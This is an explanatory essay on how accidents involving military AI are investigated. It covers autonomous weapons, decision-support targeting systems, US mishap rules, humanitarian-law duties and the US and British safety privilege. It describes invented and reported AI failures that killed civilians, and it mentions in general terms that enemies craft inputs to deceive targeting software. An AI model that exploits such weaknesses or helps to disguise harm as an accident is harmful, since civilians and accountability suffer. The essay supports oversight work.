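# Investigating accidents involving military AI: how inquiries work, what records they need, and what is made public

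## Military AI systems and what an accident inquiry is for

An accident involving military AI is an unintended harm or loss from the use of a military system that relies on artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone was at fault. The system may kill the wrong people, hit friendly forces or crash. The state that used it usually investigates itself. The vendor, meaning the company that built or maintains the system or its AI model, often holds part of the evidence, and secrecy rules limit what outsiders learn. An inquiry can serve two purposes. A safety investigation aims only to prevent a recurrence, while an accountability investigation produces findings that others may use for discipline, prosecution, claims or public explanation.

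Many AI failures are hard to foresee. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper on the law of war from the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) argues that the first failure may be unavoidable but its repetition often is not. In one of the paper's invented cases, an army tests an autonomous drone thoroughly, even on the clothes that people in the region usually wear. During a month of operations, the drones still kill several civilians because the software misclassifies people wearing a traditional clothing pattern when it is seen from one particular angle. Several platoons report similar deaths. Nobody in this case is careless, but investigators who connected the early reports could have spared the later victims. Kwik assumes that the army is acting in good faith. Critics have also accused militaries of describing incidents as accidents when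 they were caused by outdated intelligence or bad targeting habits. Without an inquiry, nobody can tell whether an incident was a real accident or had one of these other causes.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Armed forces use AI for logistics, surveillance, cyber operations and fighting. Two kinds of system most directly affect who gets attacked.

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once it has been activated. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", a description of the sort of thing it may attack. The person who launched the weapon does not choose the specific target and may not know what it will be, or exactly when and where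 the strike will fall.

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, is an autonomous weapon that contains no AI in the modern sense. It is a loitering munition, a drone that finds a target and crashes into it, and it seeks out radars. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes such older weapons as predictable, with simple tracking functions. Russia's Lancet, widely used in Ukraine, reportedly picks its targets with AI. Autonomy and AI are therefore separate matters. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons although most run on simple rules, and that a weapon may use AI for a task such as navigation without being autonomous. People define an autonomous weapon's target profile, test the weapon, decide where and when to use it, and switch it on, but software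 carries out the steps closest to the harm.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans to people who then decide. The US military's Maven Smart System is one example. A 2024 US government release, cited in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), described how Maven helps soldiers identify and strike targets and helps the chain of command approve strikes. NATO acquired a version from the vendor Palantir in 2025. The people who approve a strike read the software's output but may fail to check it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the war with Iran, has said that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", but this does not establish how much they relied on the software. It also leaves open whether AI had a part in selecting the target of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February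 2026, a question Democratic senators asked afterwards. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists over-reliance on the output as one of the main risks of these systems.

The line between weapons and advisory software can shift during a mission. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that some loitering munitions switch between a mode in which a human authorises the attack and one in which the software carries it out. Partly for that reason, they would group weapons and advisory software together for oversight wherever AI contributes to a decision to use lethal force. The distinction is still useful in an inquiry because it helps investigators work out where to look for the last human decision before the harm.

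### The five stages of an inquiry

Civil aviation has the most settled definition of what investigators do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), on civil air accidents, defines a safety investigation as gathering and analysing information, drawing conclusions about causes and contributing factors, and, where appropriate, making recommendations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out a similar sequence for AI, consisting of collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. An inquiry meant to bring about change must also follow up on its recommendations, so the work can be divided into five steps: securing the evidence, reconstructing events, finding causes, making recommendations and following up.

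In the case of Kwik's drones, investigators would secure the evidence by collecting the aircraft, the video, the exact version of the software and the log, a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, outputs, settings and user actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the shortest-lived evidence within reach first, since the contents of a model's working memory exist only briefly and few systems save them. Investigators can then reconstruct what the sensors picked up, how the software classified it, who had activated the drone, and under what instructions.

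It makes sense to look for causes only after that, and there will rarely be just one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a study of AI software that carries out tasks by itself, traces incidents to the design of the system, the context it worked in and the demands of the task. With the drones, the causes might include training images that lacked the angle involved in the fatal accident, a test plan with the same gap, and a reporting channel that didn't tell platoons about each other's incidents. Each cause calls for a different recommendation, because retraining the model, for example, wouldn't fix the reporting channel.

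Follow-up means checking that the army made the change and that it worked. It is easy to neglect because the report is already finished by then. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. That judgement concerns civilian AI, where researchers at least have public databases of incidents to study.

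### Four properties of AI that complicate the stages

**Behaviour is learned.** An engineer investigating a Harpy could in principle read its program and find the rule behind a strike. A modern AI model contains no such rule, because its behaviour emerges from patterns in the examples its developers train it on. The explanation for a failure may be something those examples lacked, and developers do not always know what their model has learned. In another of Kwik's invented cases, officers under pressure consult a targeting adviser built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and phrase their questions urgently without noticing. The model has learned to infer urgency from phrasing and puts speed ahead of accuracy. Civilians end up among the approved targets, to the shock of everyone, including the engineers. Research has shown that the wording of a question can change the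 output of such models in unforeseen ways. Investigators could find the cause in Kwik's case only if they had the officers' exact words, because a list of the targets would show that the answers were wrong but not why.

By the time investigators arrive, the version of the system that failed may no longer exist. Vendors update their models, and some systems use online learning, so they keep adjusting to new data while in operation. Some lawyers worry that this could invalidate a weapon's legal review as soon as the weapon is put into use. Kwik considers this worry often overstated, because a change to individual weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) does not fundamentally alter the model's behaviour.

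The natural test after an accident is a replay, in which investigators run the same version of the system on the recorded inputs to see whether it behaves the same way. But a provider can update a model without notice, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version was running as an unsolved research problem. Many models also use some randomness to produce their output, so even the right version may give a different answer the second time. A military can freeze a model when it deploys it, which makes replay easier but gives up some ability to adapt as the enemy adapts.

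**The path from input to output is hard to read.** Even if investigators have the right version and inputs, and the replay reproduces the error, they may not know why it occurred. Some models are transparent by design, and engineers can fit others with tools that generate explanations, though Kwik warns that these explanations may be incorrect or misleading.

How much an investigator can establish depends heavily on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can inspect its weights and training data and test whether someone tampered with them. The firm that uses it can compare logs, instructions and the documents the assistant drew on, but cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs, and has to infer the rest with much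 lower confidence. A military that buys its model from a vendor has the same kind of access as the financial firm. A foreign government whose citizens died in a strike has less to work with than the regulator, because it sees the damage but usually none of the inputs.

**Failures depend on the surroundings.** AI systems often do much worse in conditions unlike those of their training, including differences that a person would think irrelevant. Engineers call this brittleness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Even a system trained on varied terrain may perform badly in the tropics if its developers test and tune it only in temperate Europe. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a cat, and image classifiers labelled it an elephant while people still saw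 a cat.

On a battlefield, an enemy may also cause an error on purpose by crafting inputs that deceive the software, and needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Investigators must therefore consider deliberate deception as well as malfunction. They also need to know the light, the viewing angle, the terrain and what people were wearing, even though the site may be under fire or in enemy hands. A laboratory test that fails to reproduce the error proves little if it leaves out those conditions.

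### Why civil rules do not fill the gap

Civil aviation has long had rules for who investigates an accident and what happens to the report. They are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, and that investigators do not apportion blame or liability. The state where the accident happened runs the investigation. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative to take part, and a state that lost citizens may send an expert. A preliminary report is due within 30 days. According to ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation*, the investigating state must publish the final report, within twelve months if possible. If it takes longer, the state must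 issue a public progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. EU law also requires every member state to have a permanent investigation body that is independent of the aviation authorities and takes instructions from nobody.

None of this binds a military investigating its own aircraft. Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, limits the treaty to civil aircraft and classes aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft. State aircraft still need permission to enter another state's airspace, and governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when regulating them, but the Article 26 duty to hold an inquiry does not cover state aircraft. The absence of a pilot makes no difference, since Article 8 covers pilotless aircraft. The European Union's regulation also excludes accidents involving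 military aircraft unless the member state concerned decides otherwise.

A government could copy the civil model voluntarily, but parts of it fit military AI badly. The EU regulation broadly defines an accident as an event in which an aircraft is seriously damaged or disappears, or someone is badly hurt by being aboard, by touching part of it or by its jet blast. It excludes injuries "inflicted by other persons". A drone that flies perfectly but fires a missile at the wrong house would hardly meet that definition, and a decision-support system is not an aircraft at all. The civil model also has the state where the accident occurs investigate it. After a strike abroad, that would be the country under attack, which may hold the site and the wreckage but has none of the attacker's logs.

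The EU's AI Act likewise does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*), whether a public body or a private company does the work. According to Recital 24, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the military exclusion exists because public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other paragraphs of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change Article 2(3).

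The exclusion depends on how a system is used. If an army uses a system sold for civilian purposes for targeting, that use falls outside the Act, so the Act's duties on logging and incident reporting do not apply to it. If a vendor sells one system for both markets, the Act covers the system and the vendor must comply, but the military use stays exempt. Investigators might then benefit from records that the vendor created for its civilian customers, but the Act gives them no right to such records for the military use.

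International humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict is fought, requires states to investigate some incidents, but its rules are less detailed than Annex 13. In practice, each state must decide for itself who conducts the inquiry, what records investigators use, and what it publishes.

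## Accident, lawful harm or violation

When a military system causes harm, officials first have to decide what kind of event it was, because each kind leads to a different inquiry. If a drone crashes during an exercise, safety investigators examine it. If the same type of drone kills a farmer in wartime, the case may go to staff who assess civilian casualties or to criminal investigators, or nobody may look into it. The same software fault could cause both events. Officials have to decide early, when they know little about the cause.

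### Mishaps under US rules

The US armed forces call an accident a mishap. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an instruction amended in 2019, defines it as an unplanned event that damages the department's property, injures or sickens its personnel, or harms other people or their property through the department's activities. This definition is broad enough to cover both an aircraft crash and a sprained ankle at work, which the Air Force's *Mishap Investigation Process* gives as examples. Officials first ask whether the event caused death, injury, illness or damage, and then whether the outcome was intended. If it was not, the event is a mishap, and the rules apply unless it falls under one of 21 exemptions.

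Officials then assign a class according to the cost or the worst injury, whichever gives the higher class. The Naval Safety Command lists the current thresholds, which are higher than those in the 2019 text.

| Class | Property damage | Injury or illness |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people admitted to hospital |
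| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Time off work beyond the day of the injury |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |
| E | Less than $25,000 | Any other injury |

Class A to C mishaps require a safety investigation. A Class A mishap on duty usually also requires a legal investigation, the department's name for an accountability investigation. A less severe mishap requires one too if officials expect litigation, disciplinary action or strong public interest.

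Cost is a poor guide to how much an accident involving AI matters. Military Times' *DOD is rethinking what defines a major aviation accident* (2019) reported that the F-35 fighter's coatings and sensors are so expensive that even a towing accident can reach Class A. Accidents involving cheap drones can instead be rated too low. The loss of an aircraft normally counts as Class A, but the Defense Department's instruction exempts drones weighing less than 1,320 pounds. If a small drone crashes because its software misread the terrain, the crash might be rated Class D or E, even though every other drone running that software has the same fault.

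The instruction requires no further action on most combat losses, because it exempts damage and injury caused directly by an enemy, including during manoeuvres in response to a perceived threat. An enemy can make a drone crash by deceiving its AI software. Officials could reasonably class that loss as enemy action, and the instruction would then not require anyone to investigate the weakness the enemy exploited.

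The instruction also exempts some harm from weapons that work as intended, such as expected damage in tests and combat training. It does not make clear whether a strike that hits its intended target and kills civilians is a mishap. The definition of a mishap covers injury to outsiders, and the exemptions do not mention civilians killed by US fire. But if a crew meant to destroy a building and did so, officials could say the outcome was intended and no mishap occurred. The instruction has a category for "civilian catastrophic" mishaps, but units must report these to the US workplace safety agency within eight hours, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of employees. Investigators need a different procedure for a strike such as the one on the school in Minab.

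### Civilian harm and suspected violations

A civilian-harm assessment examines whether a use of force hurt civilians or damaged their property, how badly, and why. It does not require suspicion that someone broke a rule. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that some states assess every use of force as the last step of the targeting process, partly to learn from mistakes and examine possible claims. The assessment may lead to compensation, to a payment without admission of liability, or to a prosecution. In the United States, officials open an investigation if they judge a report of civilian harm to be credible.

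Such assessments may still reveal little about civilians. Kwik, drawing on Hathaway and Khan's research into US practice, notes that the assessments lack resources and mostly examine whether an attack achieved its military aim.

An incident is a suspected violation of international humanitarian law when there is reason to believe that someone broke that law. Civilian deaths alone are not sufficient reason. According to an essay on AI and war crimes investigations published by Just Security, harm to civilians is lawful if the attackers did not deliberately target them, the harm was not excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and the attackers followed the other rules, including the requirement to take precautions. The gravest violations, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, are war crimes.

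The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people of any nationality suspected of grave breaches, the conventions' term for certain very serious violations, and to either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. States must also suppress all other violations, for example through discipline or new regulations. According to Bo and colleagues, a state that fails to investigate alleged serious violations breaches its own obligations.

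The law leaves the rest to the state, including how to investigate, what evidence to collect and how strong it must be. States do not have to share details of their procedures and rarely do. When two armies each describe a strike as an accident, outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether they applied the same test.

In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published non-binding guidelines by Lubell, Pejic and Simmons that partly fill this gap. According to Bo and colleagues, the guidelines say that an investigation should be independent, impartial, prompt and effective, and that investigators should use all feasible means to establish the facts. A commander at the scene may have to preserve evidence, but ongoing fighting can make it unfeasible to collect evidence there. According to the Just Security essay, states have hardly addressed what evidence it is feasible to collect from weapons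 that rely on AI.

The guidelines also cover administrative investigations, which are fact-finding inquiries that can examine problems across an organisation and conduct not serious enough for a criminal trial. Bo and colleagues consider them especially important for autonomous weapons, because violations may result more often from many people's combined failures than from one person's intention. Many existing procedures start only when someone alleges a war crime, so they could miss such cases.

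### What the users could foresee

The Just Security essay divides unintended harm into three kinds: harm from a risk that the attackers foresaw and the law allowed them to take, harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and harm that the attackers could have foreseen and prevented, which could be a violation. The physical evidence can look the same in all three cases, so investigators have to establish what people knew or should have known.

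The essay argues that AI makes this harder for two reasons. First, users of an autonomous weapon are normally uncertain about what it will strike, so investigators cannot treat that uncertainty as a sign of carelessness. Second, programmers and engineers may have made some of the important decisions long before the attack. Unless the military has set out who was responsible for knowing what, investigators will struggle to say who should have seen the danger.

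SIPRI's report similarly concludes that technical complexity makes it harder to distinguish a design defect from a user's malice or a state's systemic negligence. A military can also use this complexity to present a harmful incident as an accident, and outsiders cannot easily check the explanation.

Some state representatives at a SIPRI workshop held the opposite view. They argued that users of an autonomous weapon specify what it should attack and under what conditions, which makes it easier to link their decisions to the consequences. This is plausible for intent, since the settings would show if a user had set the weapon to attack trucks. But to establish whether the user knew that the software sometimes mistook buses for trucks, investigators would need the manual, the training records and the test results.

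Even with that evidence, the legal standard is unsettled. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime and whether an attack can violate the ban on targeting civilians if nobody meant to hit them. Some argue that a commander who knew an available software update would make a weapon more accurate could be negligent for failing to install it.

### Whether the first failure makes the second foreseeable

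Kwik defines a genuine accident as a failure that occurs despite all feasible precautions, or one that nobody could have foreseen despite due diligence or extensive technical training. He intends both his invented cases to meet this definition. In the first, the platoon commanders had no data indicating the drones' problem with the clothing pattern. In the second, the language model that inferred urgency from officers' questions had performed reliably in tests and earlier deployments. Testers might have discovered the problem by simulating a stressful operation, but Kwik notes that people who know they are in a simulation may write differently.

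He criticises what happened next, when both systems stayed in use for a month and only a report by a non-governmental organisation exposed the adviser's errors. The danger had been there from the start, but the failures had made it possible to learn about it. Kwik argues that once this information is available, it is unreasonable to keep using the system despite the warnings. The first death may therefore be an accident and a later one not, even though both have the same technical cause.

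One argument for this view is that every drone running the same algorithm shares its faults, so a failure in one platoon is evidence about the drones in all the others. Commanders would learn much less about other soldiers from one soldier's mistake. Kwik therefore expects commanders to act on such a failure even if their own drones have never failed.

But commanders can act only on information that reaches them. Kwik accepts that a platoon commander who sees one wrongful death may take it for an isolated malfunction of the kind common in war. He also accepts that a decision-maker who did not know of a risk lacks the guilty mind needed for a crime, even if the risk was technically knowable. One failure may therefore not be enough to make another foreseeable; that may take several reports and someone at headquarters to compare them.

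This means that commanders would remain blameless in a military that never collects such reports. Investigators could avoid this problem by asking what the organisation would have known with a working reporting system. The lack of such a system would itself be a finding, although one better suited to an administrative investigation than to a criminal trial.

Deciding what counts as the same failure is also difficult. In the drone case, the commanders could at first know only that the drones were killing local civilians. Kwik thinks they should act on the broadest plausible explanation. They could ground the drones, or fly them only where surveillance found no local civilians. Merely checking that nobody nearby wore distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because at that stage the commanders would only be guessing that the clothing played a role. In the targeting adviser case, the only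 safe response would probably be to suspend the system.

The description could be broader still. Kwik writes that AI systems in use will eventually meet situations that their testers did not foresee. An army that knows this can predict that some failure will occur, though not which one. In the terms of the Just Security essay, even the first death might then count as a foreseen risk. Calling the first failure unforeseeable should therefore not end the inquiry, because investigators would still have to ask whether the army was entitled to take that risk.

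Kwik presents his approach, which includes repeated review of systems already in use, as best practice, not binding law. The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. His claim is most convincing in a narrower form, that a failure becomes foreseeable once reports of similar failures have reached someone with the power to act.

### Five events

If an autonomous drone flies into a hillside during a training exercise, the crash is a mishap, and its class depends on the cost, the injuries and the size of the drone. When a loitering munition destroys the target set up for it, the damage is expected and so does not count as a mishap, but destroying a parked truck instead would.

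Suspected friendly fire requires both a safety investigation and a legal investigation, regardless of the cost of the damage. This would cover cases such as the Patriot air-defence shootdowns of 2003. The Department of Defense also requires a notification within 48 hours. Its definition of friendly fire covers US and allied forces and the aid workers who accompany them, but not local civilians. If software mistakes a US soldier for an enemy fighter and a strike kills the soldier, both investigations must follow, but the friendly-fire rule requires neither if the same mistake kills a villager.

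When outdated data lead a military to attack a building that stopped being a military site years earlier, a weapon that hits the building has worked as intended, so the mishap rules may not apply. Any resulting deaths warrant a civilian-harm assessment, and investigators should also treat the strike as a suspected violation if there is reason to think the attackers skipped a feasible check. The strike would be hard to call a genuine accident in Kwik's sense, because planners know that buildings change use.

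An officer can misuse a system's output even when the software has not failed. For example, a decision-support system might correctly report that a vehicle resembles one used by an armed group, and an officer might treat this as proof and order a strike. Whether the officer broke the law depends partly on the guidance on such matches in the manual and the training. If many officers made the same error, an administrative investigation would be more useful than a case against one of them, because it could examine the training.

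Suppose an operator notices that the software has marked an ambulance as a target and cancels the strike. Nothing was damaged, so there was no mishap, but the event could be a near miss, which the Department of Defense defines as an undesired event that would have caused harm or loss under slightly different circumstances. The department's instruction only tells officials to consider treating the event as a near miss under their own service's guidance. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) allows safety investigations of hazards as well as mishaps, and some events may be reported voluntarily.

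Voluntary reporting may work badly for decision-support systems. Rejecting poor suggestions is part of an operator's normal job, so an operator who rejects a suggested strike on an ambulance may not think the event worth reporting. Yet it reveals the same fault as a fatal strike would. Kwik notes that US Army doctrine already calls for units to learn from near misses to prevent civilian casualties. If near misses count as warnings, they can also make a later failure foreseeable.

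### When the system only passed on bad data

Officials may disagree about whether a strike based on outdated data was AI-related. In a hypothetical case, an old database entry lists a building as a barracks, the software proposes it as a target, and an officer approves it. On a narrow view, an event is AI-related only if the AI malfunctioned. This strike would not count, because the software processed the entry correctly and an officer with a paper list might have made the same mistake. The narrow view has some merit, because blaming the AI could divert attention from the people who failed to update the database.

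Software can make bad data more dangerous without changing it. It may leave out the date of an entry, give an old entry the same confidence score as a recent one, or produce targets faster than anyone can check them. The Just Security essay lists relying too heavily on certain types of data among the systemic failures that could cause harm when militaries use AI.

The US mishap rules already contain a broader test. When a Class A or B mishap is "system related", the office that manages the equipment must analyse the hazards that contributed to it. The Department of Defense defines a system for this purpose as a combination of people, products and processes that provide a capability. By that definition, the people who maintain a target database and the procedure for checking its entries are both part of the system.

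It makes sense to use the broad test at the start of an inquiry and the narrow one at the end. If AI helped to produce, rank or present the information behind a strike, investigators cannot rule out its influence until they have seen its records. They may then conclude that the strike would have happened without the software. If officials decide at the outset that the event had nothing to do with AI, the records that could prove them wrong may be lost.

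## Separate investigations for safety and for blame

After a serious accident, investigators need the people involved to admit their mistakes, but those people may keep quiet if they fear punishment. The US Air Force therefore investigates many accidents twice. A safety board looks for ways to prevent a recurrence. An accident board, the Air Force's usual form of accountability investigation, then questions the witnesses again and writes a report for the public. A rule called the safety privilege keeps the safety board's reasoning and confidential interviews from the accident board, the courts and the public. The Air Force developed this system for aircraft crashes, and the reasons behind it apply only partly to AI.

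### Two boards for one accident

The safety board normally goes first. Under Department of the Air Force instruction DAFI 91-204, it has 30 days to investigate a Class A or B mishap and another 15 to brief the commander or official who ordered the investigation (the convening authority). If officials suspect a crime, a criminal investigation takes precedence.

The board may promise a witness confidentiality, but only case by case, when the witness seems reluctant to talk or seems to have an interest in withholding information. According to The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025), investigators must explain that the Air Force does not use privileged information to punish anyone. If a witness lies after receiving the promise, the entire statement loses its protection. If the board makes no promise, the interviewer must warn the witness that the accident board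 will receive the statement and that it may become public.

Safety boards can make such promises after aviation, space, guided-missile, directed-energy, nuclear and friendly-fire mishaps, but normally not after ground accidents or when investigating hazards. Senior safety officials can make an exception for complex systems if a critical witness will not talk otherwise. A drone crew could therefore get a promise after a crash, but the operator who cancelled the strike on an ambulance probably could not.

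When the safety board has finished, it must give the accident board all its non-privileged evidence, such as data recorders, audio recordings and personnel records. It must hand over complete originals, not edited or marked copies. It also passes on the witnesses' names, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing. It does not pass on confidential statements or anything derived from them, its analysis, findings on cause and recommendations, or any photographs and simulations that reveal its reasoning. Commanders may not use the withheld material to discipline anyone, establish liability or decide whether to order an accountability investigation.

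The accident board follows U.S. Air Force instruction AFI 51-307, *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019). The board cannot start until the safety board has released its evidence and witnesses. The accident board's legal adviser checks the evidence for privileged material, and a board member who sees any must normally leave the board. Witnesses testify under oath, without a promise of confidentiality. The board's president first tells them that the government may use their testimony in disciplinary action and litigation and may release it to the public. Witnesses must not mention what they told the safety board in confidence.

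The president then gives an opinion on the cause of the accident, if the evidence makes that cause more likely than not. A cause here is something without which the accident would not have happened. The public can read this opinion but not the safety board's, which may differ. The public also cannot see the safety board's recommendations, so it cannot check whether the Air Force followed them.

Some accidents involving AI would fall outside this arrangement. The instruction exempts enemy action and suspected friendly fire from the accident board, although friendly fire still requires another kind of accountability investigation. After a ground accident, the board reports only the facts unless an Air Force legal office authorises it to give a cause. If software in a ground vehicle led to a fatal collision, the public report might describe the collision but not give its cause.

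### The law behind the privilege

The privilege comes from the courts. In 1956 a B-25 bomber crashed shortly after taking off from Denver. Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued the manufacturer of the propeller assemblies and demanded the Air Force's investigation report as evidence. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Air Force could withhold the testimony of private parties who had taken part in the investigation, any conclusions based on that testimony, and the Air Force's own deliberations and policy recommendations.

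The court did not protect the findings of the Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage, because the prospect of a lawsuit would not inhibit their work. The Air Force then offered to release those findings without the mechanics' opinions, but the court rejected the offer as too narrow. The privilege did not cover even a mechanic's opinion that the manufacturer's negligence had caused a defect, and a judge, not the Secretary of the Air Force, had to decide which passages to withhold.

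*United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984) concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. An Air Force pilot was severely injured while ejecting from an F-106 in 1973 and sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. Two of the companies wanted the confidential statements that the pilot and an airman had given to the safety board. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act's exemption for internal government documents covered the statements, since people could otherwise use the Act to get around the privilege that protects such statements in lawsuits. *The Breadth of Work-Product Protection* (1984), an article in the Justice Department's *FOIA Update*, read the decision as protecting even purely factual statements.

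In *Weber*, the Court assumed, without deciding, that the statements were privileged. It also did not need to decide whether the exemption covers statements by civilians, because both witnesses belonged to the Air Force. That question matters for accidents involving AI, where the most important witnesses may be civilian engineers working for the vendor.

Congress has also regulated accountability investigations of aircraft accidents, in section 2254 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*. The final report must give the investigators' opinion on the cause if the evidence is sufficient, and otherwise describe any contributing factors. Nobody may use the investigators' opinion as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident. The section's definition of an accident investigation excludes safety investigations, and the section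 does not create the safety privilege.

The law also requires a military department to release unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other factual information on request before the final report appears. The material must be of a kind that could be released with the report, and early release must not harm the investigation or national security. The law applies only to aircraft accidents, so it would cover the crash of an autonomous drone but not the failure of a decision-support system in a command post.

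### The British arrangement

In Britain, the Defence Accident Investigation Branch makes the first enquiries. It is part of the Defence Safety Authority, which sits outside the military chain of command. The authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations* described the process in June 2023, and an updated version, *DSA 01.4* (2025), followed in April 2025. Units must report deaths, serious injuries, certain other accidents and near misses. The head of the branch decides whether to send investigators, who usually make a first assessment within 48 hours. The authority's director general then decides whether to order a Service Inquiry or a less formal "non-statutory" inquiry, or to leave the matter to a military command.

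The Armed Forces Act 2006 provides the legal basis for a Service Inquiry. Its panel takes evidence on oath, with specialist support from the branch, and can seek orders that compel civilians to testify. A single investigator can carry out a non-statutory inquiry but cannot compel witnesses. The authority does not routinely publish the results of these non-statutory inquiries outside the defence ministry.

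After a death, the authority normally sends the full report of a Service Inquiry to the next of kin and to the coroner, the official who investigates the death. It publishes a redacted version about 15 months after the inquiry begins, unless the event is too sensitive. The British public can therefore often read a safety inquiry's findings and recommendations, which the US Air Force would not release.

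The British standard describes the branch's investigations as free of blame. However, it contains no equivalent of the American promise to witnesses and does not specify whether the armed forces may later use a witness's statement for discipline. Its openness about findings may therefore come with less protection for witnesses.

### The argument from candour

Air Force officials defended the privilege in much the same terms in *Machin* and *Weber*. Together with the rules on sharing evidence, their argument has three premises:

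1. Preventing the next accident requires candid information about the last one.
2. Some witnesses will be candid only if investigators promise not to use their statements against them.
3. Accountability investigators can still get the facts from other evidence.

If all three are true, the privilege makes the armed forces safer at little cost to accountability.

The officials relied mainly on their experience. In *Machin*, the Air Force's Inspector General credited its safety programme with a steadily falling accident rate, but better aircraft and training could also have lowered it. He added that investigators could not compel anyone to testify, so they had to offer witnesses something. The British power to seek witness orders suggests that a promise is not the only way to get testimony.

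The general responsible for safety investigations told the courts in *Weber* that much of what witnesses contributed was conjecture, speculation and opinion. Witnesses who are ordered to testify may answer direct questions, but an order is unlikely to make a mechanic volunteer a suspicion about their own work. The promise is therefore most useful when investigators do not yet know what to ask.

### When the evidence is in the logs

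Machin's recollection of the propeller was important because he was the only survivor. After an accident involving AI, investigators may have a log that shows what the software displayed, which images an officer opened and how many seconds the officer took to approve the strike. The log doesn't depend on anyone's candour, so the first premise applies to a smaller share of the evidence than it did in 1956.

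Logs rarely show why people acted as they did. If an officer approved a target after four seconds, the officer may have trusted the software blindly, checked the target earlier on another screen, or followed a superior's order to work faster. Investigators need candid interviews to find out which. This is a good reason to protect the interview, but not the log, which the system records whether or not anyone is promised protection.

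One could reply that people will avoid leaving records they expect to be used against them. Officers might discuss doubts aloud instead of typing them, and commanders might ask vendors to log less. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may already exempt one kind of routine data, collected by the services' flight-monitoring systems, from freedom of information requests. The Secretary must first decide in writing that the data is sensitive and that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the need to withhold it. The written decision is open to the public.

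That law limits public access to the data but still lets investigators use it. The U.S. Air Force instruction lists flight-monitoring data among the restricted evidence an accident board may gather. The same approach would suit AI logs. Requiring units to keep logs would address the danger of reduced logging more directly than the safety privilege would.

The line is harder to draw when a confidential interview leads investigators to a record. Suppose an engineer tells the safety board in such an interview that someone changed the software's confidence threshold the night before a strike, and the board then finds the change in a settings file. The most sensible reading is that the engineer's statement stays privileged while the file goes to the accident board. Although the privilege covers information derived from a confidential statement, and so might seem to cover the file, the file existed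 before the interview, and the safety board must hand over all non-privileged facts.

Replays raise a similar problem. The Department of the Air Force treats an animation as non-privileged if it uses only recorder data, and as privileged if it includes the safety board's analysis. By analogy, the accident board should receive the output from rerunning the model on the recorded inputs. If the safety investigators altered the inputs to test a theory, the results would be privileged because the choice of tests would reveal their reasoning. The accident board would have to devise its own tests, so it would need a working copy of the same model version as well as the log.

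*Machin* supports more openness than the current rules seem to allow. Government engineers who test a failed model do much the same job as the mechanics who examined the B-25, and they have no obvious reason to be less honest if a court may read their conclusions. A judge might therefore order the release of their reports, including their opinions on whether the vendor was negligent.

### When the witness works for the vendor

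The Inspector General argued in *Machin* that industry representatives "could not be expected to find their company at fault" if others could use their reports against the company. This concern is greater with AI because the vendor's engineers may be the only people who know what the training data lacked. DAFI 91-204 allows safety boards to promise confidentiality to contractors who designed, built or maintained the equipment and who take part in the investigation.

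But unlike an airman, a company has lawyers and earns money from the system, and the military can write a duty to cooperate into its contract. Under the current rules, a board may also offer a promise of confidentiality to someone who appears to have an interest in withholding information, so a vendor with more to hide has a stronger claim to protection. The vendor could disclose a known defect to the safety board in confidence, and the accident board and the victims' families might never learn of it.

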